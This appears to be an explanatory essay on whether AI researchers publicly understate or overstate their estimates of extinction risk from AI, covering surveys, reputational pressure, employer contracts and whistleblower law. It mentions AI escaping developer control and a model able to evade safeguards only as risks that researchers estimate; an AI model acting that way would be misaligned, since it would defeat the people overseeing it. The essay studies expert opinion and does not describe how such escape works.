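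It can be rational to think less of someone whose warning didn't come true, since the outcome can be evidence about her judgement. But it should be very weak evidence if she gave a low probability. Suppose her audience thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a sound judge and the risk really is 5%, and a 50% chance that she is an alarmist and the risk is only 0.1%. If no disaster follows, the chance that she is a sound judge should fall from 50% to about 49%. If she had instead warned of a 95% risk, it should fall to about 5%.

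Listeners rarely ask how likely a danger is and whether that probability justifies precautions. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Kat Woods urges them to do so instead of writing off people whose warnings didn't come true. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* describes how AI safety researchers get drawn into the same mistake. When people ask whether the researchers "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model, they are tempted to reply that nobody did, which accepts that even one failed warning would be shameful. The essay also suggests that people who see real risks from AI are probably afraid to mention them, though this is a guess about their motives.

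The quality of the evidence also affects how much blame people expect. Participants were more willing to warn when the evidence of danger was objective, such as an asteroid that anyone could see. If the asteroid missed, nobody could say the warner had imagined it. The case that AI could cause extinction depends much more on argument, so anyone who warns about it is asking the audience to trust her judgement.

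### What climate scientists published

Climate science has a long record of real forecasts, so it is a useful check on experiments that use imaginary ones. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed evidence that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had underestimated several important changes and that overestimates were less common. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation so highly that they lean towards less alarming predictions.

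A cautious estimate can come from a rule about evidence, even when no one is hiding a belief. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future rapid acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. Each author may have honestly reported what the models supported, but the range was lower than it would have been if they had included their best guess about the ice.

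Scientists can also avoid drama by not studying the worst outcomes, in which case there may be no estimate to understate. A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised in Improve the News' *Climate Study*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to warming beyond 3°C and to the possibility of climate change causing human extinction.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Many studies of climate impacts relied on an extreme emissions scenario that the IPCC now regards as implausible. Of 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970, 48 had expired by the end of 2020, and all of those were wrong. About 43% of the 79 didn't mention any uncertainty.

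These findings are compatible if the incentives depend on who is speaking. An IPCC report needs the agreement of many authors and governments, any of whom can object to an alarming sentence, whereas an individual who predicts an apocalypse may get a headline. The same researcher might be restrained in an official assessment and much bolder in an interview. Most published p(doom) figures come from individuals, so it is risky to treat the least-drama argument as evidence that these figures are too low.

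### When the subject is disreputable

Fear for her reputation could stop a researcher from examining a risk at all, as well as from sharing an estimate she already has. The philosopher of science Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls this a reputation trap. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature.

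In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced excess heat this way. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce it, and most physicists concluded that the claim was false. Price doesn't object to that conclusion, but he thinks it should have been provisional. He argues that scientists instead ignore newer results because "everyone knows", from the failure of the early replications, that cold fusion is pseudoscience. Any scientist who looks at the new results with an open mind risks being thought a crank, so few respected scientists do, and the subject stays disreputable.

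Price then compares the consequences of each kind of mistake. If scientists investigate cold fusion and find nothing, they lose some time and money. If they ignore it and it works, the world loses a source of clean energy. He thinks some catastrophic risks are similar, because investigating a false alarm takes few resources, while missing a real danger could lead to millions of deaths.

Price's evidence that the trap exists is mostly anecdotal. The editors of a physics journal declined to send a cold fusion paper out for review, and a physicist on an anthology's selection committee vetoed one of Price's essays on the subject. The editors and the physicist may have feared for their reputations, but they may also have thought the work was poor.

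The main objection is that scientists' distrust of fringe claims usually serves them well. Price accepts this, and agrees that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. His own example shows the danger of being too open-minded. In 2015 he was encouraged by reports about Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have a reactor that produced commercially useful heat, and he wrote that fraud and measurement error seemed increasingly unlikely explanations. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee, and Rossi sued. The evidence that emerged before the case was settled in 2017 didn't inspire much confidence in Rossi's claims, and Price thought a demonstration he attended later that year didn't either.

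Scientists who had ignored Rossi lost nothing by it. Price could reply that he had asked them only to look, and that one failure doesn't show that looking is a waste of time. But he admits he isn't sure how science could become more open to such claims without "opening the floodgates". Checking one fringe idea takes little work, but checking all of them would take a lot, so somebody has to choose which ones to check.

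AI risk was once in a similar position. When Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn were planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, Price remarked that some of its topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's reputation would make the subjects respectable enough for others to study. Many of the field's leading scientists now talk openly about extinction from AI, so the subject is no longer off limits, though particular estimates may still be.

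Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that some critics still dismiss existential risk from AI too easily. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called talk of such risk "fearmongering". Price replies that the worse a potential disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously, so anyone who dismisses it needs a very strong case. He draws a comparison with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted thought the real figure was about 1 in 100.

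Price's principle is about which risks deserve attention and precautions, and it doesn't make any of them more probable. A researcher who believed the probability of a disaster was 2% but published 10% because the stakes were enormous would be misreporting her estimate, even if her motive was admirable. Price also considers the worry that the principle would let people demand almost anything by describing a big enough disaster, however improbable. He says this isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people have claimed are "very far from tiny". But if only the most worried people are willing to publish estimates, those probabilities will be higher than the ones the field as a whole would give.

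The *Nature* editorial also argued that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes University of Zurich research that tested this by giving people different texts. Those who read about existential threats became more afraid of them, but remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. Researchers who stay silent for fear of distracting the public may be worrying unnecessarily.

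### Making it safer to warn

If warnings become easier to give, people will give more of them, and most of the unlikely disasters they warn about won't happen. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect, points in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* to a large body of research showing that people respond more slowly after too many false alarms. Similarly, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* says workplace accidents continue despite ample warnings partly because workers have taken the same risk many times without getting hurt. Some reluctance to warn is therefore useful, and a good remedy should protect well-founded warnings more than careless ones.

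Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous warning systems, in which an institution would publish estimates, arguments and evidence from experts without the experts' names. In their first experiment, people were more willing to warn anonymously, which supports part of the idea. But the researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warnings seriously. Real anonymous experts have no such assurance, so the experiment left out the main drawback of anonymity, which is that readers have less reason to trust the warning. They can't check the expert's past forecasts or find out who pays her, and they know she has little to lose if she is wrong.

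The institution could reduce that drawback by verifying each expert and publishing her qualifications and type of employer. In a small field, though, colleagues might be able to identify her from a description such as "senior safety researcher at a leading AI company". Anonymity might also do little to help the people who speak next, because they would still be the first people anyone could blame.

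Another suggestion, which Caviola and colleagues propose but didn't test, is for organisations to ask all their experts routinely, say every six months, to list the dangers they see and estimate their probability. Experts would then be answering a question rather than volunteering an alarm, which should help those who stay silent because they don't want to seem alarmist. Their estimates won't necessarily be honest, since an expert whose manager will read her answer can still write 1% when she believes 5%.

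They did test whether stating the probability helps. When a risk didn't occur, people found the warner more trustworthy and blamed her less if she had said how likely it was. Similarly, Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that in research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people were more likely to trust and follow snow and ice warnings that included a probability.

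However, a low probability can make the warning less convincing before the outcome is known. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, asked 389 policymakers to rate two statements that might appear in a United Nations climate report. One gave a 5% chance of temperatures rising by at least 6.3°F, and the other a 95% chance of a rise of at least 3.8°F. Both could come from the same forecast, but the policymakers found the 5% statement less credible. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was about as large among judges and lawyers. It was roughly twice as large among 201 doctors, who rated estimates of how much a treatment would shorten hospital stays.

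An expert who publishes a 5% estimate may therefore protect herself from blame later but persuade fewer people now. If she cares more about prompting action than about her reputation, she has a reason to omit the number or inflate it.

The wording of a forecast also affects how much people trust it. University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) describes eight experiments in which people had more confidence in a prediction when it used the phrase "a small chance" than when it used "unlikely" for the same event. The phrase "a small chance" draws attention to why the event might happen. The underlying paper, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, reports that the effect held regardless of people's politics and their beliefs about climate change, but weakened when the projected figures were higher than they expected.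 Extinction from AI is more extreme than most people expect, so careful wording may help least with that warning.

Joint statements address the problem of being the first to warn, because everyone speaks at once and shares the blame. This is part of the appeal of open letters, including those signed by staff at AI companies. But joint statements lose precision, since people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 50% can sign the same text only if it doesn't give a number. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no estimate of that risk.

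Climate scientists have issued joint warnings for decades, and *Climate and nature emergency* defends them on the grounds that none has proved to be a false alarm. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because a broad warning is harder to prove wrong than a dated forecast. The article concedes that governments have done far too little in response, except about the ozone layer. A joint statement can show that many scientists are worried and protect them from ridicule, but finding out how likely each of them thinks a disaster is still requires asking them individually.

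## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and can they detect estimates that were held back?

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and most claims about the probability "AI researchers" assign to extinction are based on its results. The researchers answer in private, so they have less reason to fear ridicule than someone who publishes a number under her own name. But the surveys don't record what the same people say in public, so they can't show whether researchers who sound calmer in public are holding back their real estimates. The answers also may not represent the field's beliefs, since nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey didn't reply.

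### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal to take its survey. In 2023, 2,778 of them took part, about 15% of those invited. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They offered participants $50 and published the answers without names.

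AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It gives different versions of its questions to different people, and 1,321 answered this one (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high probabilities.

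AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

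The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, so the doubling overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can move the median a lot. If 51 researchers out of 100 say 10% and the other 49 say 5%, the median is 10%. If two of the 51 say 5% instead, the median falls to 5%. AI Impacts also doesn't survey the same people each year, so some of the change may come from differences in who replied.

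These surveys show roughly which estimates are unpopular among researchers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% caused alarm in September 2026, yet about half of the researchers who answered in 2024 had given at least 10%. They didn't necessarily agree with him, because he was talking about extinction within the next decade, while the survey question had no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment. A researcher could consistently give 20% for the survey's event and 1% for Hubinger's.

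A well-known survey result can also become the consensus that people use to judge later estimates. Kauk asked 241 large language models the AI Impacts question and reports that they estimated the risk at 10%. He warns that this isn't independent evidence, because the models were probably trained on published polls of experts. Human respondents may have seen the earlier polls too, so a researcher who wants to sound reasonable would know which number to give, even in private.

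### How much the wording matters

In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When the survey question was about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, although the two events sound very similar. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the reason isn't clear, though differences in the definitions and wording may be part of it.

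Wording also affected the 2023 estimates of risk. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, though no individual contradicted herself, because different people answered the two versions.

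If researchers gave 5% in an anonymous survey and 10% in public, differences in question wording could easily explain the gap. Testing whether researchers adjust their estimates in public requires identical wording in both settings.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic objection, that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the project, responds to such criticism, which she thinks has led people to underrate the method. On wording, she can point out that AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways in 2023 and that the median was at least 5% each time.

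That is good evidence against the idea that one odd phrase produced the result, but weaker evidence against the complaint about suggestion, because all four questions mentioned extinction. In the most general one, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and people who have to fill in five boxes tend to put at least a little in each.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all. They say AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a forecast reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are. AI Impacts partly agrees, and warns that nobody knows how accurate expert forecasts of unprecedented events are. But a survey that is useless as a forecast may still be a good measure of opinion, which is what we need to find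 out whether researchers hold their estimates back. The answers also show that researchers are widely divided, since a quarter of the respondents in 2024 gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

A more serious problem is that many respondents may have had no estimate until AI Impacts asked for one. Few respondents to the 2023 survey had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. A researcher who comes up with 10% only to answer the question, and never mentions it again, isn't withholding a belief from the public.

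Critics also point to the organiser's interests. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and Scientific American connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly counts AI among the threats to humanity's existence. An organiser's or funder's interests can influence which questions go into a survey, but respondents choose their own answers. Those interests could still distort the results if researchers who dislike the organisation ignore its invitation.

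O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) has its own view of existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls the team's findings a corrective to media hype and describes existential risk as an idea that grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". Karanam was also the main person who sorted the survey's written answers into categories, a task that takes judgement.

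### Why only 3% said extinction worried them most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 AI researchers whose names they found on papers posted to a public archive since 2020. They offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 5.3% finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses.

The survey asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered mentioned existential risk. This may seem inconsistent with newspaper reports that half of AI researchers think there's at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable.

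Both can be true because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction and be certain that criminals are already using it to defraud people. She can honestly answer "10%" to AI Impacts and "fraud" to UCL. Fraud may worry her more because it is happening now, or because she works on preventing it, and she may not think about extinction until somebody asks.

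The AI Impacts survey supports this explanation. Its respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. So the group whose median estimate was a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment was more worried about misinformation. The two surveys' results would probably have been much more alike if both had used the same questions.

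The 3% figure also looks less striking beside the other answers, since even the most common worry, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents. Another 4% mentioned alignment or control of AI, and 1% mentioned disempowerment, which AI Impacts combines with extinction in its question. If the UCL team had put all three in one category, it would have included up to 8.4% of respondents and been one of the largest.

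The UCL survey is also not good evidence that researchers secretly fear extinction. Of its respondents, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was similar in universities and in industry. If companies were frightening their staff into silence, we might expect the share to be lower in industry, even in an anonymous survey. But people who fear extinction may be more likely to join AI companies to work on safety, which could hide such an effect.

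In Field's survey of 111 experts, a respondent could agree that people overstate catastrophic risk while assigning it almost any probability. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5% would agree if she believes most people say 30%.

| Survey | Responses analysed (whole survey) | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
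| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| UCL, summer 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% (5.3% finished) | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Agreement with statements about AI risk | Safety researchers far less likely than others to say people overstate the risk |

### The people who didn't answer

Nonresponse bias occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose a survey goes to 12,000 researchers, and 4,000 of them think the risk is at least 10%. Because the subject matters to them, 15% of this group reply, compared with 7.5% of the other 8,000. The survey then receives 600 replies from each group, for a response rate of 10%, as in the latest AI Impacts survey. Half the replies put the risk at 10% or more, although only a third of the researchers hold that view.

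The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to the real result. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply in 2024, the 51% of respondents who gave at least 10% would correspond to about 34% of everyone invited. If they were half as likely, the share would be about 68%.

The error in these examples depends on how much more willing one group is to reply than the other. It would be just as large if 60% of the worried researchers and 30% of the rest had replied. A low response rate is a problem because it leaves so many people's views unknown. When 10% of people reply and 51% of them give a high estimate, the true share could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%. If 90% had replied, it would have to be between 46% and 56%.

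Nobody knows whether the published estimates are too high or too low. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened the survey, which would make the estimates too high. The reader also credited the survey team with trying to prevent this. The invitations revealed little about the questions, so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinion of AI risk, and the payment gave people who didn't care about the subject a reason to answer. Both probably helped, but the invitations named AI Impacts, and anyone can look up what the project does.

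Another gap is in who gets invited. AI Impacts finds people through conferences where AI companies have been publishing less, so it thinks its 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies. These staff also have the most money at stake, and a survey that hardly reaches them can't provide much evidence about whether their employers keep them quiet.

### When the respondents choose themselves

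Polls that don't start from a list of researchers have a bigger problem with who takes part. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that an absurdly high number. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports, and Palisade acknowledges, that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

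These interviews show what a few well-placed people will say on camera, but they don't show whether people in general give higher or lower numbers in public than in private. Irving's figure is five times the median in the anonymous survey, but that compares his public answer with other people's private ones.

The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a figure. With only 50 respondents, three like-minded colleagues can noticeably raise the average. Leaving out people who decline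 to give a figure can distort it further, because they may still have an opinion about the risk.

The technology site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, about a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. That share is close to the AI Impacts result, but a catastrophe can be much milder than extinction, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

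### How to find estimates that people hold back

An anonymous survey can show that a belief is more common than public debate suggests. To show that people hold it back because of their audience, researchers have to change the audience and see whether the answers change.

The simplest way to detect held-back estimates is to recruit researchers, tell a random half that their names will appear beside their answers, and ask everyone the same question about AI risk. Because the split is random, the two groups should hold similar beliefs, and any large difference between their answers would be caused by the publicity. The organisers would also have to count the people who drop out after learning they'll be named, since refusing to answer is one way of holding an estimate back.

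This would need a large sample because estimates of AI risk vary so much. If their standard deviation is about 25 percentage points, which is plausible given the 2024 answers, a survey with 100 people in each group could easily miss a five-point difference between the groups. A survey with 1,000 in each would very likely detect it.

The overall average could also hide the effect, because the pressure may differ between professional groups. If being named led university researchers to lower their estimates by three points and researchers in safety organisations to raise theirs by three, the average of two equally large groups wouldn't change. So the organisers should compare named and anonymous answers within each group.

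Caviola and colleagues ran such an experiment only with members of the public, who imagined a virus. They also asked 500 machine-learning researchers about criticism, but did not ask them how large a risk was.

Even with random assignment, the anonymous group have to believe that they are anonymous. A list experiment avoids this problem because nobody has to give the sensitive answer. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed employer in the last five years", and say only how many are true of them. The other half also see a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". If the first half average 1.7 true statements and the second half 2.2, about 50% of respondents must agree with the fifth, but nobody can tell which ones. If only 35% agree when asked directly under their own names, about 15% seem to be hiding their view.

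The method has drawbacks. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that all five statements are true of them. The method also measures only whether people's estimates are above or below a chosen threshold, and it is imprecise. With 500 people in each half, the estimate of 50% could easily be off by twelve points in either direction, so a gap of 15 points would be barely detectable. A survey at a safety organisation would need a different fifth statement, such as "I think the chance is below 1%", because that is the unpopular view there.

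Researchers can also ask people to guess their colleagues' answers. Michael and colleagues did this with language researchers, though not for the probability of a disaster. If half of a department puts the risk at 10% or more, but its members guess on average that only a fifth do, many of them have a reason to keep quiet. The gap wouldn't prove that they do. Bayesian truth serum, a method for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, also uses such guesses.

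The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panellists to predict what the others will say about the pace of AI progress, but that question isn't about risk. The AI Impacts and UCL surveys measure what researchers say in private and don't compare it with what they say in public.

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. By the end, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction.

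IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the method limits pressure to conform. It should, because nobody can blame a particular expert for an unusual rating. But if ratings converge between rounds, the experts may have persuaded one another, or they may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. Naming a random half of the experts would help separate these explanations. Persuasion should affect both halves about equally, so any extra convergence among the named experts would probably come from concern for their reputations.

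A cheaper study could start with researchers who have already published an estimate. Suppose 60 of them gave a probability for the same harm by the same date, and the average was 10%. If an independent organisation asked them the same question anonymously and the average was 18%, some of them would probably be understating their beliefs in public, though nobody could tell which. The organisation would have to ask soon after they published, because a few months of progress in AI could change their minds.

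## Do employers and funders push published estimates down or up?

Surveys reach few staff at the leading AI companies, so the best evidence about the pressure on them comes from contracts, open letters and what they have said under their own names. That evidence shows incentives to report both lower and higher estimates of risk. An AI company can punish employees who alarm the public, but it may also gain from alarm that makes its products look powerful. Safety organisations need donors to believe that the danger is real.

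Each of these incentives, if it were strong enough to change what people publish, would leave a different pattern.

| Possible influence | Who would raise the alarm | What they would say, and when | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the employer | Former staff, and current staff who hide their names | Higher estimates after leaving, or once their shares are safe | High while employed |
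| Marketing | Executives and press officers | Warnings shortly before a sale, with assurances about the company's own product | Low |
| Safety jobs and grants | People paid to reduce the danger | Higher estimates after joining a safety organisation, lower ones after leaving | Low |
| Attention | Anyone who wants an audience | Short, alarming numbers while AI is in the news | Low |
| Conformity in safety groups | Members of those groups | Higher estimates in front of colleagues than in private | Low, whereas a low estimate would cost them standing |

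### What an employee can lose

Staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares, but the share price alone gives them little reason to keep quiet about risk. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares in a company worth $2 trillion, and her warning would lower the share price by 0.1%. She would lose $2,000 of the $2 billion that shareholders would lose in total. If the company can take her shares away, however, she could lose all $2 million.

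In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement promising not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, although he expected to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

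The agreement restricted criticism of OpenAI and didn't mention forecasts. Kokotajlo gave his 70% estimate in 2023, while he still worked there, and Jan Leike, then one of the company's research leaders, gave his range of 10–90% the same year. A former employee can state a probability without blaming anyone, but a journalist who hears "70%" will probably ask whether OpenAI is making things worse, and someone who had signed the agreement could not safely answer. She might avoid the subject altogether.

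In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and that some of them feared retaliation. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

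The signatures suggest that people were afraid of their employers. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. The other four all worked at OpenAI. We would expect this if speaking out is more dangerous for people who could still lose their jobs. But the letter mentions human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI without giving a probability for it, so the signatures aren't evidence that anyone shaded an estimate.

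Kokotajlo is one of the few people whose estimates we can compare before and after they left their employer. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he told the New York Times that the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity was 70%, the same figure he had given as an employee. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have been holding his estimate down. But he was willing to lose a fortune to speak freely, so he is a poor guide to what more cautious colleagues did.

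### Does the law protect someone who publishes a probability?

Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. These laws were little help to the people who signed *A Right to Warn*, because building a dangerous AI system may be legal.

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to show that the company broke any other law. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel for them.

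SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon and a system escaping its developer's control. Human extinction would exceed the threshold.

Even so, the law would probably not protect an employee who posted online "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone". It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not posts on social media or interviews with journalists. It applies only to staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not qualify. A general forecast about future AI may also be too vague to count as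 a report of a specific danger from the company's own activities.

The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, can protect people who go to the press. Whistleblowers usually have to report the problem to the authorities first, unless the danger is urgent. The rules cover only breaches of the law, so they don't cover an opinion about the probability of extinction.

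An employee with test results showing that a model can evade its safeguards is therefore much better protected than one who has only an estimate. If the second employee publishes her estimate, her main protection is her employer's fear of bad publicity.

### Careers that reward building

Employers can also influence what researchers think about without threatening anyone. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen people who worked on AI or biotechnology, many of them very senior. The interviewees tended to attribute their fields' culture to economic incentives. Several said technical work paid best and so attracted the best problem-solvers, and one described people interested in policy leaving Washington for California and then returning to research because of the salaries.

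Many of them also found the research more enjoyable. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy at all, because he found it partly boring and partly distressing. A researcher like him might never publish a risk estimate, even if his employer encouraged it, because he has never tried to form one.

Another interviewee gave a more principled reason for silence, saying that a warning about a destructive technology can prompt others to explore it. That could justify leaving out technical details, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a bare probability, because a would-be attacker learns very little from it.

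Interviewees often presented themselves as unusual in caring about catastrophic risk. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another (pluralistic ignorance), or that the study may have attracted the few who do care. Because the sample was only fifteen people, recruited largely through personal contacts, it can't show which explanation is right. The study also predates the current wealth and prominence of AI companies, and it didn't test whether anyone had changed a published estimate.

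### What staff said in 2026

By July 2026, warning about AI had become much more respectable inside the leading AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of their employees asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. These employees included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

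An employee takes little risk in signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. The letter warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but didn't mention extinction or give a probability. Some signatories went further when commenting in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described a "deadly race" and wrote that companies had to slow down together for humanity to survive.

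Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In posts reproduced by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers softened this in the press but expressed fear to him privately. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build the technology before less responsible rivals did.

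Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought the risk from existing models was low, but worried that systems that improve themselves could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

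Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also supported Coxon, making clear that he was writing in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks didn't give a probability, but he said AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. He said the developers carried on anyway because of commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible competitors.

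Anthropic responded the next day. It said it regularly tested its models for dangerous capabilities and favoured a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models, according to a New York Times report that The Straits Times republished as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

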